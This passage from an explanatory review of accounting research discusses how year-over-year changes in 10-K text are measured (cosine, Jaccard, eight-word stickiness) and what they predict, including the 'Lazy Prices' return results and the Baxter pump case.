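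The SEC issued a release in 2003, midway through this period, telling companies to cut or revise out-of-date text. The release may have slowed the decline, but scores still fell over the period as a whole.

Falling scores, like unchanged text, have to be compared with how much the business changed. The period from 1997 to 2006 includes the boom and crash in technology shares but ends before the 2008 financial crisis. If companies went through less upheaval in the later years, their MD&As should have changed less, and the lower scores would not be a sign of worse disclosure. To show that MD&As became less responsive, a researcher has to compare companies that had equally large economic changes in different years.

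The weaker price response also has more than one possible explanation. Amel-Zadeh and Faasse say that Brown and Tucker attribute it to an increase in boilerplate. Cohen and colleagues later proposed instead that the information was still there and investors had become slower to notice it. Amel-Zadeh and Faasse's own figure of 37 basis points is an average over 1993 to 2014, so it shows that a response existed but not whether it kept shrinking after 2006.

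Roulstone (2011) responded to the paper in an eleven-page *Discussion*, which the *Journal of Accounting Research* printed directly after it.

### Other reasons for text to change

Later researchers have found that the amount of revision also depends on things other than the company's business. Each of these makes it harder to conclude that a high score reflects news or that a low score reflects neglect.

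A change in who writes the report can also affect the score. Czerney and Sivadasan (2021), in *The Relative Influences of Changes in Officers and Auditors on Annual Report Textual Disclosures*, found that at smaller companies, a new chief financial officer or a new outside auditor appears to have the greatest influence on the MD&A. The auditor's influence on the footnotes extends to large companies. If the bottler hires a finance chief who dislikes the old text and rewrites it, its score will rise even if nothing happened to the business. But companies sometimes replace their finance chief because something has gone wrong, so a researcher can't simply discard these cases.

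Another is pressure from short sellers, who profit when a company's share price falls. *Short‐selling pressure and year‐over‐year MD&A modifications* (Maharjan and Lee, 2022) used Regulation SHO, an SEC experiment that lifted a restriction on short selling for a randomly selected group of companies. Managers of these companies therefore had more to fear from short sellers. From 2005 to 2007, the selected companies modified their MD&As less than the companies that were not selected.

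This is stronger evidence than most in the field, because the SEC chose the companies at random. The selected companies' businesses should not have been more stable than the others', so the difference in their text most likely came from the threat of short selling. Managers' incentives can therefore hold down the score even when the business is changing just as much. Maharjan and Lee report that the effect was stronger at companies with moderately good news, so a company that leaves its text alone isn't necessarily hiding bad news.

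The SEC can also cause revisions, even at companies it hasn't written to. In *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018) examined how a comment letter to one company can lead others to modify their Risk Factors sections. If the SEC writes to a rival bottler about its drought warning, our bottler may rewrite its own warning before it gets a letter too.

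### From management's discussion to other disclosures

Researchers have also measured year-over-year modification in other parts of the 10-K. Li (2023), in *Litigation-Disclosure Modifications in the 10-K*, studied what companies write about lawsuits, both under Legal Proceedings and in the notes to the accounts. Li found that companies were modifying these disclosures less, confirming a concern of the SEC and the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets US accounting rules.

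Li defines a modification as litigation content that appears in this year's filing but not in last year's. This counts additions but not deletions, whereas a cosine score changes with both. The choice makes sense for lawsuits because a new case is usually news, while a company may delete an old one just because it has ended.

In other sections, a score showing little change can be a reason for confidence rather than suspicion. Amel-Zadeh and Faasse describe a 2015 study in which Peterson, Schmardebeck and Wilks compared the footnotes where companies explain their accounting policies. Companies whose footnotes stayed more similar from year to year had higher-quality earnings. A company that keeps changing how it describes its accounting may also be changing how it calculates its profits, which makes its figures harder to compare across years.

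In *Financial Statement Similarity*, Brown, Ma and Tucker (2023) used a measure based on cosine similarity to compare the items in companies' financial statements rather than their text. They asked whether the SEC is more likely to scrutinize a company when the relations between its items differ from those in its industry or its own past. With the 2011 paper's method, a researcher would use the accounts to judge whether the text should have changed, whereas here they looked for suspicious changes in the accounts themselves.

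Financial statements are more informative for some companies than for others, however. Brown, Hinson and Tucker (2024), in *Financial Statement Adequacy and Firms' MD&A Disclosures*, studied how companies use the MD&A to compensate when their statements contain relatively little information. For such companies, a measure of economic change taken from the accounts could miss much of what happened. An MD&A that explained those changes well would then fall in the "puzzling" corner of the table above, because the text would be heavily revised while the business looked steady.

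## How much text is carried over each year, and why the share grew

Brown and Tucker found that modification scores fell over time, but they studied only the MD&A, and their data ended in 2006. Dyer and colleagues studied whole 10-Ks up to 2013 and also found that companies carried over more text each year, both in number of words and as a share of the report. Companies had first added much of that text because of new rules.

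### Counting repeated passages

Most of the measures described so far compare how often each word occurs. Dyer and colleagues instead count the words in sentences that repeat an eight-word phrase from last year's 10-K, and turn the count into a percentage:

stickiness = sticky words ÷ all words in this year's text × 100

Suppose the bottler revises three sentences:

| 2024 report | 2025 report | Sticky words |
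|---|---|---|
| We sell our drinks through grocery stores in eleven states. | We sell our drinks through grocery stores in twelve states. | 10 of 10 |
| A drought could raise the price of the water we use. | The price of the water we use could rise in a drought. | 0 of 12 |
| Sales rose because stores ordered more in summer. | Sales fell because stores ordered less in summer. | 0 of 8 |

The first sentence keeps its opening eight words, so all ten of its words count as sticky, even the new number. The second sentence means the same as before, but the longest phrase it keeps, "the price of the water we use", is one word too short to count. The third keeps at most three words in a row from last year. Ten of the 30 words are therefore sticky, so the stickiness is 33 percent.

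The cosine similarity of the two passages, using plain word counts, is 35 ÷ √(37 × 42), or 0.89. It is high because most of the words in the second and third sentences occur in both years. The change from rising to falling sales barely affects the score, whereas the phrase rule treats that whole sentence as new. But the phrase rule also treats the rearranged drought warning as new, although the warning contains no new information for investors.

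Stickiness also doesn't reflect deletions, because it measures only the share of this year's words that came from last year's report. If the bottler cut half of its report and copied the rest, its stickiness would be 100 percent.

### Sticky text tripled while reports doubled

The median 10-K grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to almost 50,000 in 2013, and the number of sticky words roughly tripled. Dyer and colleagues show the yearly values only as a chart, but they also estimate average growth rates. The total number of words grew by about 4 percent a year and the number of sticky words by about 7 percent, after adjusting for differences in company size, debt, losses and several other characteristics. Compounding their estimates from 1996 gives this smoothed path:

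| Year | All words (1996 = 100) | Sticky words | Sticky share of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2000 | 116 | 132 | 114 |
| 2005 | 141 | 188 | 133 |
| 2010 | 170 | 266 | 157 |
| 2013 | 191 | 329 | 172 |

On this estimate, the sticky share rose by about 70 percent. In the unadjusted figures, it rose by about 40 percent, because the number of sticky words tripled while the length of the whole report slightly more than doubled.

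To see what the smaller figure would mean, suppose that half of a 23,000-word report was sticky in 1996. Tripling its 11,500 sticky words gives 34,500, or about 70 percent of a 49,000-word report in 2013. Of the 26,000 words added, 23,000 are sticky, so new text has grown only from 11,500 words to 14,500.

Dyer and colleagues found very similar trends when they followed a constant set of companies, so the growth doesn't simply reflect changes in which companies were listed.

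### Tracing the growth to new rules

Dyer and colleagues used a topic model called Latent Dirichlet Allocation to find out what the added text was about. The model finds groups of words, called topics, that tend to occur in the same documents. "Actuarial", for instance, is much more common in text about pensions than in text about most other subjects. The model then estimates how much of each report belongs to each topic. If it attributes 1.5 percent of a 40,000-word report to pensions, the report has about 600 words on that topic.

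The researchers have to choose the number of topics and name them. Dyer and colleagues tried models with between 10 and 400 topics and found that the statistical fit improved little beyond 150. To test whether the topics made sense to people, they gave two coders sets of six words, such as "debt, loan, facility, term, inventory, revolving", and asked which word didn't belong (here, "inventory"). With 150 topics, the coders picked the intended word 86 and 89 percent of the time, more often than with 200 or 250.

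Three of the 150 topics grew far more than the rest. The table compares their median length in 1996–97 with that in 2012–13:

| Topic | Added words | Stickiness | Main rule behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair value and impairment | 4,317 | 84% | SFAS 157, an accounting standard on estimating what assets are worth |
| Internal controls | 2,216 | 90% | Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, on checks against accounting errors and fraud |
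| Risk factors | 2,093 | 86% | Item 1A of the 10-K |

The next topic on the list, customer accounts, grew by only 590 words.

The timing strongly suggests that the rules caused the growth. Text on fair value was almost absent before 2007 and jumped in 2007 and 2008, as companies adopted the new standard. Text on internal controls jumped between 2004 and 2005, and text on risk factors jumped in 2005. Text on internal controls later fell from a peak of 3,900 words in 2006 to about 2,100, after a rule change let auditors combine two reports into one.

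Dyer and colleagues also ran their model on 16,038 annual reports from companies outside the United States, which the SEC's requirements on risk factors and internal controls did not cover. Those reports had almost no text on either topic, and the amount did not grow. But their text on fair value grew at about the time an international standard on the subject took effect.

Together, the three topics added a little under 10,000 words to the median 10-K, which grew by about 26,000. Dyer and colleagues' conclusion that these topics account for virtually all of the growth therefore seems too strong. Part of the gap comes from using medians, because a topic that expands greatly at a minority of companies may not change the median. A safer conclusion is that no other topic grew nearly as much at the typical company.

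The new text made reports stickier because companies copied so much of it in later years. Text on the three topics was 84 to 90 percent sticky, compared with about 65 percent for text not written to comply with specific rules. Adding 10,000 words that are 86 percent sticky to the 1996 report in the earlier example would raise its stickiness from 50 to 61 percent. That is about half of the rise to 70 percent, so companies must also have copied more of their other text.

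A sticky topic can still be useful to investors. In their CLS Blue Sky Blog post, Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence say that only risk factors, of the three topics, appeared to give the market new information. More text on risk factors was associated with more trading and with share-price movements around the filing date. Most of the new information may be in the 14 percent that isn't sticky.

### Stickier text where a rule mattered less

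A rule that applies to every company matters more to some than to others. For each requirement, Dyer and colleagues compared the fifth of companies to which it was probably most relevant with the fifth to which it was probably least relevant. For risk factors, they ranked companies by how much their share prices fluctuated. For internal controls, they ranked them by how long after the end of the financial year they announced earnings, since companies with good controls tend to report sooner.

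Companies with volatile shares already wrote a lot about their risks before the SEC made it mandatory in 2005. The requirement had its largest effect on companies with stable shares, which added a lot of text that contained more boilerplate and changed less from year to year. High-risk and low-risk companies added almost the same amount of text about internal controls, and the low-risk companies' text again changed less from year to year.

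This looks like box-ticking, and some of it probably is, but a company with few risks also has fewer changes to report.

Text about fair value did not follow this pattern. Companies with many intangible assets, such as brands and patents, added more than twice as much of it as companies with few, and stickiness did not differ consistently between the two groups. Companies seem to have adapted this text to their own circumstances, so a requirement that applies to everyone doesn't always produce filler at the companies where it is least relevant.

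### Companies add warnings and rarely remove them

Fear of lawsuits also makes reports longer. Nelson and Pritchard (2014), in *Carrot or Stick?*, followed 181 companies with a high risk of shareholder lawsuits and 112 with a low risk from 1996 to 2010. The median high-risk company had 265 words of risk factors in 1996 and 6,602 in 2010. The median low-risk company had no more than 600 words in any year before the SEC made the risk factor section compulsory.

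Companies tended to add warnings when their estimated risk of being sued rose, but Nelson and Pritchard found no significant cut when the risk fell. They reported the same asymmetry in an earlier version of the paper, *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (2007). Keeping an old warning, such as the bottler's drought warning, has little downside, so they expect companies to drop one only when it becomes obviously irrelevant, like a warning in 2001 about the Year 2000 computer bug.

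The evidence that companies add text comes mainly from the high-risk companies, and for that group alone it is only borderline significant. Failing to detect cuts doesn't prove that companies made none. But Dyer and colleagues found that no topic shrank enough to offset the growth of the three main ones, which also suggests that companies seldom remove text.

If companies add warnings in bad times and keep them in good times, their reports will grow even if the risk of lawsuits is no higher at the end than at the start. This may be why Dyer and colleagues still found a strong upward trend after adjusting for litigation risk. Their adjustment used each company's current circumstances, so it could miss text left over from earlier bad times.

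Lawsuits also give companies a reason to revise their warnings. In a 2004 case against the medical company Baxter, a federal appeals court held that warnings that stayed fixed while the risks changed did not qualify for legal protection. Nelson and Pritchard measured revision with the Jaccard similarity of the two years' risk factors, using three-word phrases instead of single words. The median score was about 0.61 for companies at high risk of being sued and 0.77 for those at low risk, so the high-risk companies revised more. Even 0.61 is very high compared with the median score of 0.01 between the risk factors of different companies.

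A new rule can lower similarity temporarily. In 2005, when low-risk companies had to write new risk sections, their similarity scores dropped sharply. The scores soon returned to their earlier level because companies began copying the new text into later filings.

### Evidence after 2013

The evidence for later years comes from narrower groups of companies. *To Change or Not to Change*, by Cashman, Harrison and colleagues, compared the 10-Ks of 234 real estate investment trusts, which are companies that own or finance property. It also used three-word phrases, and found that similarity rose significantly between 2001 and 2020, with an average score of 0.66. Similarity rose in trusts of every property type.

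These trusts can keep little of their profit, so they depend on outside investors for money to expand. Cashman and colleagues argue that this gives them an unusually strong reason to write informative reports. If even they are repeating more of their text, other companies probably are too, though evidence from one industry isn't enough to establish that. Most of the period they studied also overlaps with the one Dyer and colleagues studied.

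ThinkAdvisor's *Why You Should Read Those Boring 10-K Filings* (2018) reports that the typical 10-K in the wider market grew from about 15,000 words in 1995 to more than 60,000 in 2017. It also reports that the share of text that changed each year shrank over roughly the same period, but gives no figures for the decline.

The SEC tried to reduce repetition with amendments that took effect in November 2020. The amendments required companies to summarize long risk sections and let them replace text about lawsuits with a link to another part of the report. They also let a company publish only an update to its account of how its business has developed and refer readers to an earlier filing for the rest. This option could have directly reduced the amount of text carried over each year, because a company that used it would no longer have to reprint the old account.

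*A Content Analysis of the Modernization of Regulation S-K* (Swift and Colon, 2024) examined 300 reports from 75 of the largest US companies, from the two years before the rule change and the two years after. The business and risk sections both got longer. Many companies kept their risk sections just under fifteen pages, which meant they did not have to include the summary required for longer sections.

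Swift and Colon measured repetition only in the legal section, using plagiarism software to compare each year's text with the company's other three years. The median match was 91 percent, and repetition did not change significantly after the amendments. By their count, the median legal section had only about 46 words, enough for little more than a sentence directing readers to the notes to the accounts. This suggests they are wrong to conclude that companies chose to write out a full legal discussion instead of linking to one. Most of these companies probably had no long legal section left to shorten, and the repeated text was often just the reference to the notes.

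It is also hard to tell how much the amendments affected the length of the risk sections, because the study had no comparison group and the COVID-19 pandemic began between the earliest and latest reports. Companies would have had new risks to describe even without the amendments.

### More edits but a smaller share of new text

Cohen and colleagues conclude that 10-Ks contain significantly more changes from year to year than they used to, which seems to contradict all this. Between 1995 and 2014, the number of edits in the average 10-K rose more than twelvefold, while its length rose about sixfold.

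They count an edit wherever Microsoft Word's "Compare" function marks a piece of text as added, removed or modified. Changing "2013" to "2014" is one edit, and so is inserting a new page. The share of text that changed depends on the size of the edits as well as their number:

share changed = number of edits × average words per edit ÷ words in the report

If the edits had stayed the same size, a twelvefold increase in a report six times as long would have doubled the share. The share can fall only if the average edit shrank by more than half. These invented figures show how that could happen:

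| | 1995 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the report | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| Number of edits | 50 | 600 |
| Average words per edit | 60 | 20 |
| Words changed | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| Share changed | 30% | 20% |

Edits may well have become smaller because companies were copying more. Word may mark a page the bottler writes from scratch as one or two large edits, but it will mark about fifteen tiny ones if the bottler copies last year's page and updates fifteen dates and figures. Copying can increase the number of edits this way, while most of the edited sentences still count as sticky under the eight-word rule. Yearly figures for the average size of an edit would show whether this happened.

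Cohen and colleagues give averages and include a special form for small businesses, while Dyer and colleagues give medians and leave out that form and any report under 3,000 words. These differences probably help explain why one study finds that reports became six times as long and the other finds that they only doubled over nearly the same period.

In the invented example, an investor in 2014 has four times as many changed words to read as one in 1995. But the unchanged text has grown from 7,000 words to 48,000, so the changes are harder to find.

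## The "lazy prices" study of filing changes and later returns

In February 2010, Baxter International, the medical company in the 2004 court case about unchanged warnings, filed a 10-K with new warnings about its Colleague infusion pump, which delivers drugs and fluids into a patient's veins. About two months later, the US Food and Drug Administration ordered Baxter to recall the pumps. Cohen and colleagues begin *Lazy Prices* with this case because Baxter's share price did not move when it filed the report, but fell by more than 20 percent in the two weeks around the first news articles. They then test whether companies that change their reports generally have lower returns later than companies that don't.

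### Baxter's 2009 report

Baxter's 10-Ks had been very similar from year to year until the report for 2009, in which several words became much more common:

| Word or phrase | 2008 report | 2009 report |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | 28 | 48 |
| Recall | 20 | 30 |
| Colleague pump | 28 | 79 |

Some of the wording also became stronger. In its 2008 report, Baxter wrote that the pumps might lead to "additional charges", meaning costs that reduce its profit. In 2009 it changed this to "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". In May 2010 it said it expected a charge of $400 million to $600 million for the recall.

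The stronger wording was not entirely new, because Baxter had used nearly the same words in the Risk Factors section of its 2008 report. The 2008 report also mentioned the steps Baxter had to take to resume selling the pumps in the United States. Baxter cut those words from the same passage in 2009, and that deletion may have been a better clue than the stronger wording.

Investors also already knew about the pumps' flaws. The FDA had been working with Baxter on them since 1999, Baxter had stopped selling the pumps in 2005, and a 2006 consent decree allowed the agency to recall them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA orders Baxter International to recall and destroy faulty hospital pumps* (2010). The 10-K could not have revealed the recall decision, because in its recall order the FDA rejected a repair schedule that Baxter submitted on April 8, six weeks after filing the 10-K.

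Most of the fall in the share price had another cause. On April 22, the day before the first article about the pumps, Baxter (2010) lowered its profit forecast for the year. R&D World's *Baxter Shares Plummet On Profit Outlook* (2010) attributed the cut to slow sales of drugs made from blood plasma and to the cost of health care reform, and reported that the shares had dropped $8.68 to $50.27. They were at $47.50 when news of the recall order came out, and slipped only five cents in after-hours trading, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA orders recall of Baxter pumps*. The drop after the new forecast was therefore about three quarters of the $11.45 the shares lost over this period.

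Cohen and colleagues estimate that an investor who read the new warnings and bet against Baxter could have made more than 30 percent. The investor would have been right about the pumps, but most of the profit would have been due to plasma drugs, which none of the changed passages in the paper discuss.

An earlier draft by Cohen and colleagues opened with a different example, the data-storage company NetApp. Researchers choosing from thousands of companies can nearly always find a striking case, so the evidence has to come from a test that includes the companies whose changes led to nothing.

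### How the test works

The test follows an imaginary investor who trades on the similarity scores and nothing else:

1. Score each 10-K and 10-Q against the company's report for the same period a year earlier. Repeat the test with each of the four similarity measures.
2. Each month, sort the companies into fifths by score. The cut-offs come from earlier filings, so an investor could have done the same sorting at the time.
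3. In the month after a company files its report, buy its shares if it is a non-changer, and sell them short if it is a changer. Selling short means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later.
4. Hold each position for three months, by which time most companies have filed another report.
5. Each month, subtract the average return of the changers from that of the non-changers.

Baxter filed its report on February 23, so its shares could have entered the test in March and stayed until the end of May, a period that includes the April fall.

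The average in the last step can weight companies equally or by market value. With equal weights, a $50 million company counts as much as a $50 billion one, so the result may depend on small companies whose shares are hard to trade. With value weights, the result depends mostly on large companies.

Part of the difference in returns may have nothing to do with the text. The non-changers in this study are smaller on average, for example, so they will tend to do better in months when small companies beat large ones. Cohen and colleagues adjust for this with a regression on the monthly returns:

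non-changers' return − changers' return = alpha + b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × value + b₄ × momentum + b₅ × liquidity + noise

Each factor is a return. The market factor is the whole market's return minus a safe interest rate. The size factor is the return of small companies minus that of large ones, and the value factor compares shares that are cheap relative to the company's accounts with expensive ones. Momentum compares recent winners with recent losers, and liquidity compares shares by how sensitive they are to changes in the ease of trading. The regression estimates how much the strategy's return moves with each factor (the b's), and alpha is the average return left over.

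Suppose non-changers gain 1.2 percent in a month and changers gain 0.7 percent. The strategy earns 0.5 percent, or 50 basis points. If the factors account for 10 of those, the other 40 are alpha and noise. Over many months the noise should average out close to zero. Researchers judge whether it has by using a t-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error. By convention, a t-statistic above about 2 means chance alone would rarely produce so large a result.

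### What the portfolios earned

The table gives the difference between non-changers and changers in basis points a month, with t-statistics in brackets. The alphas use all five factors:

| Measure | Equal weights: return | Equal weights: alpha | Value weights: return | Value weights: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 31 (3.13) | 32 (4.21) | 34 (2.53) | 34 (2.53) |
| Jaccard | 38 (2.65) | 42 (4.31) | 56 (3.75) | 46 (3.44) |
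| Minimum edit distance | 36 (2.69) | 45 (5.46) | 39 (2.31) | 37 (2.45) |
| Simple similarity | 18 (1.20) | 27 (3.01) | 50 (2.69) | 51 (3.14) |

The strategy earned 18 to 45 basis points a month with equal weights and 34 to 58 with value weights. The 58 is an alpha for the simple similarity measure, adjusted only for the market, size and value factors. It would come to about 7 percent a year, before the costs of trading and borrowing shares.

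The weakest result is the equal-weighted return of 18 basis points for simple similarity, the measure based on "diff" or Track Changes. With a t-statistic of 1.20, it could easily be due to chance. Adjusting for the five factors raises the return to 27 basis points and the t-statistic to 3.01, so this finding depends on the adjustment.

All the other figures in the table have t-statistics above 2, so the result is unlikely to come from a quirk of one formula. The value-weighted results are generally at least as large as the equal-weighted ones, so the result doesn't seem to come from tiny companies either.

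If changes in text really carry bad news, companies that changed a moderate amount should also do moderately badly. The value-weighted alphas for each fifth, here with three factors, show this pattern for one measure but not for another:

| Measure | Changed most | Second | Third | Fourth | Changed least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | −32 | −21 | −9 | 7 | 23 |
| Simple similarity | −39 | 2 | 18 | 19 | 19 |

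With Jaccard similarity, returns rise steadily from the companies that changed their reports most to those that changed them least. With simple similarity, returns differ noticeably only for the companies that changed their reports most, and are about the same whether the others changed theirs moderately or hardly at all.

Annual and quarterly reports also give somewhat different results. Using cosine similarity and only 10-Qs, Cohen and colleagues found alphas of 49 basis points with equal weights and 35 with value weights. Using only 10-Ks and holding the shares for nine months, they found alphas of 19 basis points with equal weights and 68 with value weights. Changes in 10-Ks therefore seem to matter mainly at large companies, although the 10-K results are based on far fewer reports.

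Cohen and colleagues also ran a regression across companies each month and averaged the results over all months, a standard method called Fama-MacBeth. This let them use the exact scores and control for other predictors of returns, such as a company's size, recent share performance and latest earnings surprise. With these controls, companies with a Jaccard score one standard deviation lower had returns about 11 basis points a month lower. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average changer and the average non-changer are about 2.8 standard deviations apart, which implies a gap of about 31 basis points a month. The equal-weighted portfolios had a gap of 38 basis points, so the two methods roughly agree.

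"Lazy Prices" also finds its main result when it compares companies only within the same industry, leaves out mergers and other special events, or drops the years around the technology crash and the financial crisis.

### Where the 188 basis points come from

Readers are most likely to have seen a much larger figure. In the abstract of the published paper, Cohen and colleagues write that the strategy earns up to 188 basis points a month, or more than 22 percent a year. They got this result by ranking companies on changes in their Risk Factors sections alone, rather than in whole filings, using Jaccard similarity, equal weights and the five-factor adjustment.

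Cohen and colleagues tested five sections with four measures, two kinds of weights and three ways of calculating the return, which gives 120 estimates. The largest of that many noisy estimates is usually too high, because luck helped put it at the top. In the body of the paper, they say that the results by section vary between specifications and call them "suggestive but not definitive".

The Risk Factors result is not pure luck, however. Of the eight five-factor alphas for this section, five have t-statistics above 2. The figure for Jaccard similarity with value weights is 156 basis points. (In the working paper, the 188 appears as 0.02 in a table whose other rows are in percent, so a reader could mistake it for 2 basis points. The row for Risk Factors was apparently left as a fraction.)

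The *Internet Appendix for "Lazy Prices"* repeats the test for 2003 to 2014. The five-factor alphas for Risk Factors range from 56 to 111 basis points a month, and the specification that gave 188 in the original test gives 111. If the original test covered all 20 years from 1995 to 2014 evenly, the strategy would have had to earn about 300 basis points a month before 2003 to average 188 overall. The SEC did not yet require the section in annual reports in those years, so the later figures are a better guide to what changes in a compulsory Risk Factors section can predict.

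Even those figures are larger than most of the results for whole filings. Companies revise the MD&A more than any other section, but changes there predicted returns less strongly, with equal-weighted alphas of 11 to 22 basis points. This is probably because managers have to rewrite much of the MD&A every year to discuss new results, so a typical change is routine.

### Slow losses and mostly bad news

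On average, the prices of changers and non-changers did not react differently in the ten days before and after they filed their reports. A gap then opened gradually over the next six months and did not close. Most of the lasting effect came from the changers, whose losses kept growing, while the gains of the non-changers soon faded.

When investors are slow to absorb an earnings announcement, the price normally jumps at once and then drifts further in the same direction. After a filing change, the price drifts without the initial jump. Cohen and colleagues report that returns continued to build for as long as 18 months without reversing, whereas prices should have recovered if the later losses were an overreaction.

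The similarity scores don't distinguish good news from bad, so it may seem odd that they predict losses. The explanation is that 86 percent of the changes were negative in tone, judging by lists of positive and negative words. Suppose a positive change raises a company's later return by some amount x and a negative change lowers it by the same amount. The average effect of a change is then:

0.14 × x − 0.86 × x = −0.72x

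The 14 percent of changes that were positive in tone predicted higher returns. If half the changes were positive, the average effect on returns would be zero, and the strategy would earn nothing even though every change contained news. The strategy would also stop working if companies began to revise their reports mainly to announce good news.

The result was similar when the sample was split by tone. The alpha for Jaccard similarity was 54 basis points where the changed text was more negative than the median, and 11 in the other half, too small to tell apart from zero. The alpha was also higher where the changes contained many words about lawsuits (71 basis points, compared with 47) or uncertainty (72, compared with 44).

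### Whether readers miss the changes

Cohen and colleagues think prices react late because few investors compare a report with the previous one. Companies print last year's figures beside this year's in their financial tables, but they don't do this with the text, so an investor who reads only the new report can't tell which warnings are new. Few people may read even the new report. Cohen and colleagues cite research showing that the average company's annual report is downloaded only 28.4 times from the SEC's website immediately after filing, though some investors get reports from other services.

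"Lazy Prices" tests whether investors are missing the changes, using records of who downloaded which filings from EDGAR. It excludes mass downloads by robots and calculates the share of each report's readers who had also opened the previous year's report. If investors are missing the changes, prices should respond faster at companies where this share is high, and the changes should be less predictive of later returns.

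The results weakly support this. For all four measures of similarity, the link between similarity and later returns was weaker at companies with more comparing readers, and the difference was significant at the 5 percent level for two of them. For simple similarity, a one-standard-deviation rise in the share of comparing readers weakened the link by about 22 percent.

The changers' average returns after filing, adjusted for the type of company and given in basis points, also differ between the two groups:

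| Days after filing | Few or no comparing readers | Comparing readers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −8 |
| 3 | −2 | −19 |
| 6 | 0 | −7 |
| 30 | −27 | −14 |

The price fell within three days when readers compared reports, and later when they didn't. Most of the early fall had disappeared by the sixth day, and the loss after 30 days was too small to distinguish from zero. This counts against the idea that both falls were reactions to the same news at different speeds, because if attentive investors had moved the price to the right level, it should have stayed there.

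About a third of the filings explicitly compare financial results with earlier ones, using phrases such as "compared to last year". The alpha was 9 basis points among companies that used such phrases and 53 among the others. Cohen and colleagues conclude that investors absorb a change more easily when the company points it out.

The gap of 44 basis points is large, but both estimates are imprecise. Dividing each alpha by its t-statistic gives standard errors of about 26 and 15 basis points. If the estimates are independent, the gap has a standard error of √(26² + 15²), or about 30 basis points, and a t-statistic of only about 1.5. The fact that only one alpha is significant doesn't establish that the two differ.

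The same problem affects a test of investor distraction. Investors have less time for any one report on days with more than 100 earnings announcements. The alpha for reports filed on those days was 56 basis points, compared with 34 on quieter days, but by the same calculation, this 22-basis-point gap could easily be chance.

The download records are also limited as evidence, because investors choose which companies to study closely. Those companies may be larger or more often in the news, and their prices may adjust quickly for that reason. BloombergQuint's *10-K company filings are actually worth reading* calls the download evidence suggestive and notes that none of the studies it discusses has a great explanation beyond limited attention and complex documents.

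### Later earnings and bankruptcies

If the changes contain real news, the companies' later results should reflect it. Cohen and colleagues found that companies with lower similarity had lower operating income, net income and sales two quarters later. A Jaccard score one standard deviation lower was associated with a drop in operating income of about 0.13 percent of the company's assets. For the bottler from the earlier examples, which has $1 billion in assets, the drop would be $1.3 million in a quarter. The results were strong for three of the similarity measures but borderline for cosine similarity, which did not significantly predict net income.

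They ran similar tests for several other events:

| Later event | Measures for which lower similarity significantly predicted it |
|---|---|
| Worse earnings surprises | Cosine, Jaccard, minimum edit distance |
| More reports of major events (Form 8-K) in the next six months | Jaccard, minimum edit distance, simple similarity |
| More short selling in the next month | Cosine, Jaccard |
| Bankruptcy in the next year | Jaccard, minimum edit distance |

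The bankruptcy result is the most dramatic but one of the weakest. It holds for only two of the four measures, with t-statistics of about 2, and the paper reports the effect size as 0.00. Because bankruptcies are rare, even a small effect could matter to a lender, but these scores can't identify which companies are about to fail.

The rise in short selling complicates the view that investors overlook the changes, because some apparently notice them, or learn the same facts from other sources, and start betting against the company within a month. The strategy can keep earning money only if there are too few of these investors to move the price all the way at once. High costs are unlikely to be holding short sellers back, since the fee for borrowing shares was about the same for changers and non-changers, and changers were larger companies on average.

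### Uninformative filings or inattentive investors

Brown and Tucker took the weakening response of share prices to changes in the MD&A as a sign that the section had become less useful. Cohen and colleagues argue that the information is still there and that investors fail to use it when the report comes out. A weak response at filing fits both explanations, but they make different predictions about what happens afterwards:

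| | Price at filing | Price in later months | Later earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes contain no news | No response | No drift | No link |
| Changes contain news and investors notice | Response | No drift | Link |
| Changes contain news and investors miss it | Little or no response | Drift | Link |

The evidence from Cohen and colleagues fits the last row best. The link with later earnings is less convincing, because a company already in trouble may revise its report and go on having poor earnings, even if the new text contains nothing investors didn't know. The drift in share prices is harder to explain this way, because prices should already reflect known trouble and so shouldn't fall further because of it.

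A risk that the five factors don't capture probably doesn't explain the difference in returns. Investors normally demand higher returns for taking more risk, so the changers, which had lower returns, would have to be the safer investment. That is hard to believe, because they talked more about lawsuits and uncertainty and their later earnings were worse.

So the changes in text do seem to contain news. Brown and Tucker could still be right about the trend, but if growing inattention caused it, the later drift should have become stronger over the same years, as investors missed more of the news at first. Cohen and colleagues show instead that the strategy's good years were spread fairly evenly over their sample. This is good evidence that the result doesn't come from one unusual period, but it doesn't suggest that investors became less attentive.

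The two studies also measure the response at filing differently. Brown and Tucker measured its size regardless of direction, while Cohen and colleagues averaged rises and falls. If half the companies that changed their reports saw their stock rise by 5 percent and half saw it fall by 5 percent, Brown and Tucker would find a large announcement effect and Cohen and colleagues would find none. An average of zero therefore doesn't show that investors ignored the reports. Still, 86 percent of changes were negative in tone, so one would expect some fall on average, and Amel-Zadeh and Faasse did find lower returns around the filing date at companies that had changed their MD&As more.

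Investors may therefore notice some changes at once and miss others. A researcher could test whether attention has declined by taking changes of similar size and tone from different years and measuring what share of the total price movement happened in the first few days. If that share fell over time, it would support Cohen and colleagues' explanation. If the total movement also shrank, Brown and Tucker's view would have some support too.

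## Later tests of the finding and newer measures of change

Cohen and colleagues' data end in 2014, so their study doesn't show whether changes in filings still predict returns now that investors have read about the effect. Later tests suggest they do, but the clearest evidence for recent years comes from an investment firm. Academic tests have focused mostly on other countries and better ways to measure change.

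### Tests by investment firms

Zhao, writing for S&P Global, used data from 2008 to 2020 to rank Russell 3000 companies by the cosine similarity of single sections of their filings from one year to the next. Companies whose MD&As changed least had stock returns 4.18 percent a year higher than those whose MD&As changed most, after adjusting for the market, size, value and momentum factors. The gap was 5.26 percent for the Risk Factors section.

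Part of this gap reflects differences between industries. After controls for eight known return patterns, the gaps were 4.00 and 4.88 percent. Comparing companies only within the same sector reduced them to 2.86 and 3.92 percent.

The MD&A strategy returned more when Zhao compared more extreme groups of companies. One dollar invested in it grew to about $1.70 by the end of 2020 using the top and bottom fifths, $2.08 using tenths, and $2.55 using twenty-fifths, or roughly 4, 6 and 7.5 percent a year. But seven of the thirteen years were also in Cohen and colleagues' sample, so this is only partly a new test.

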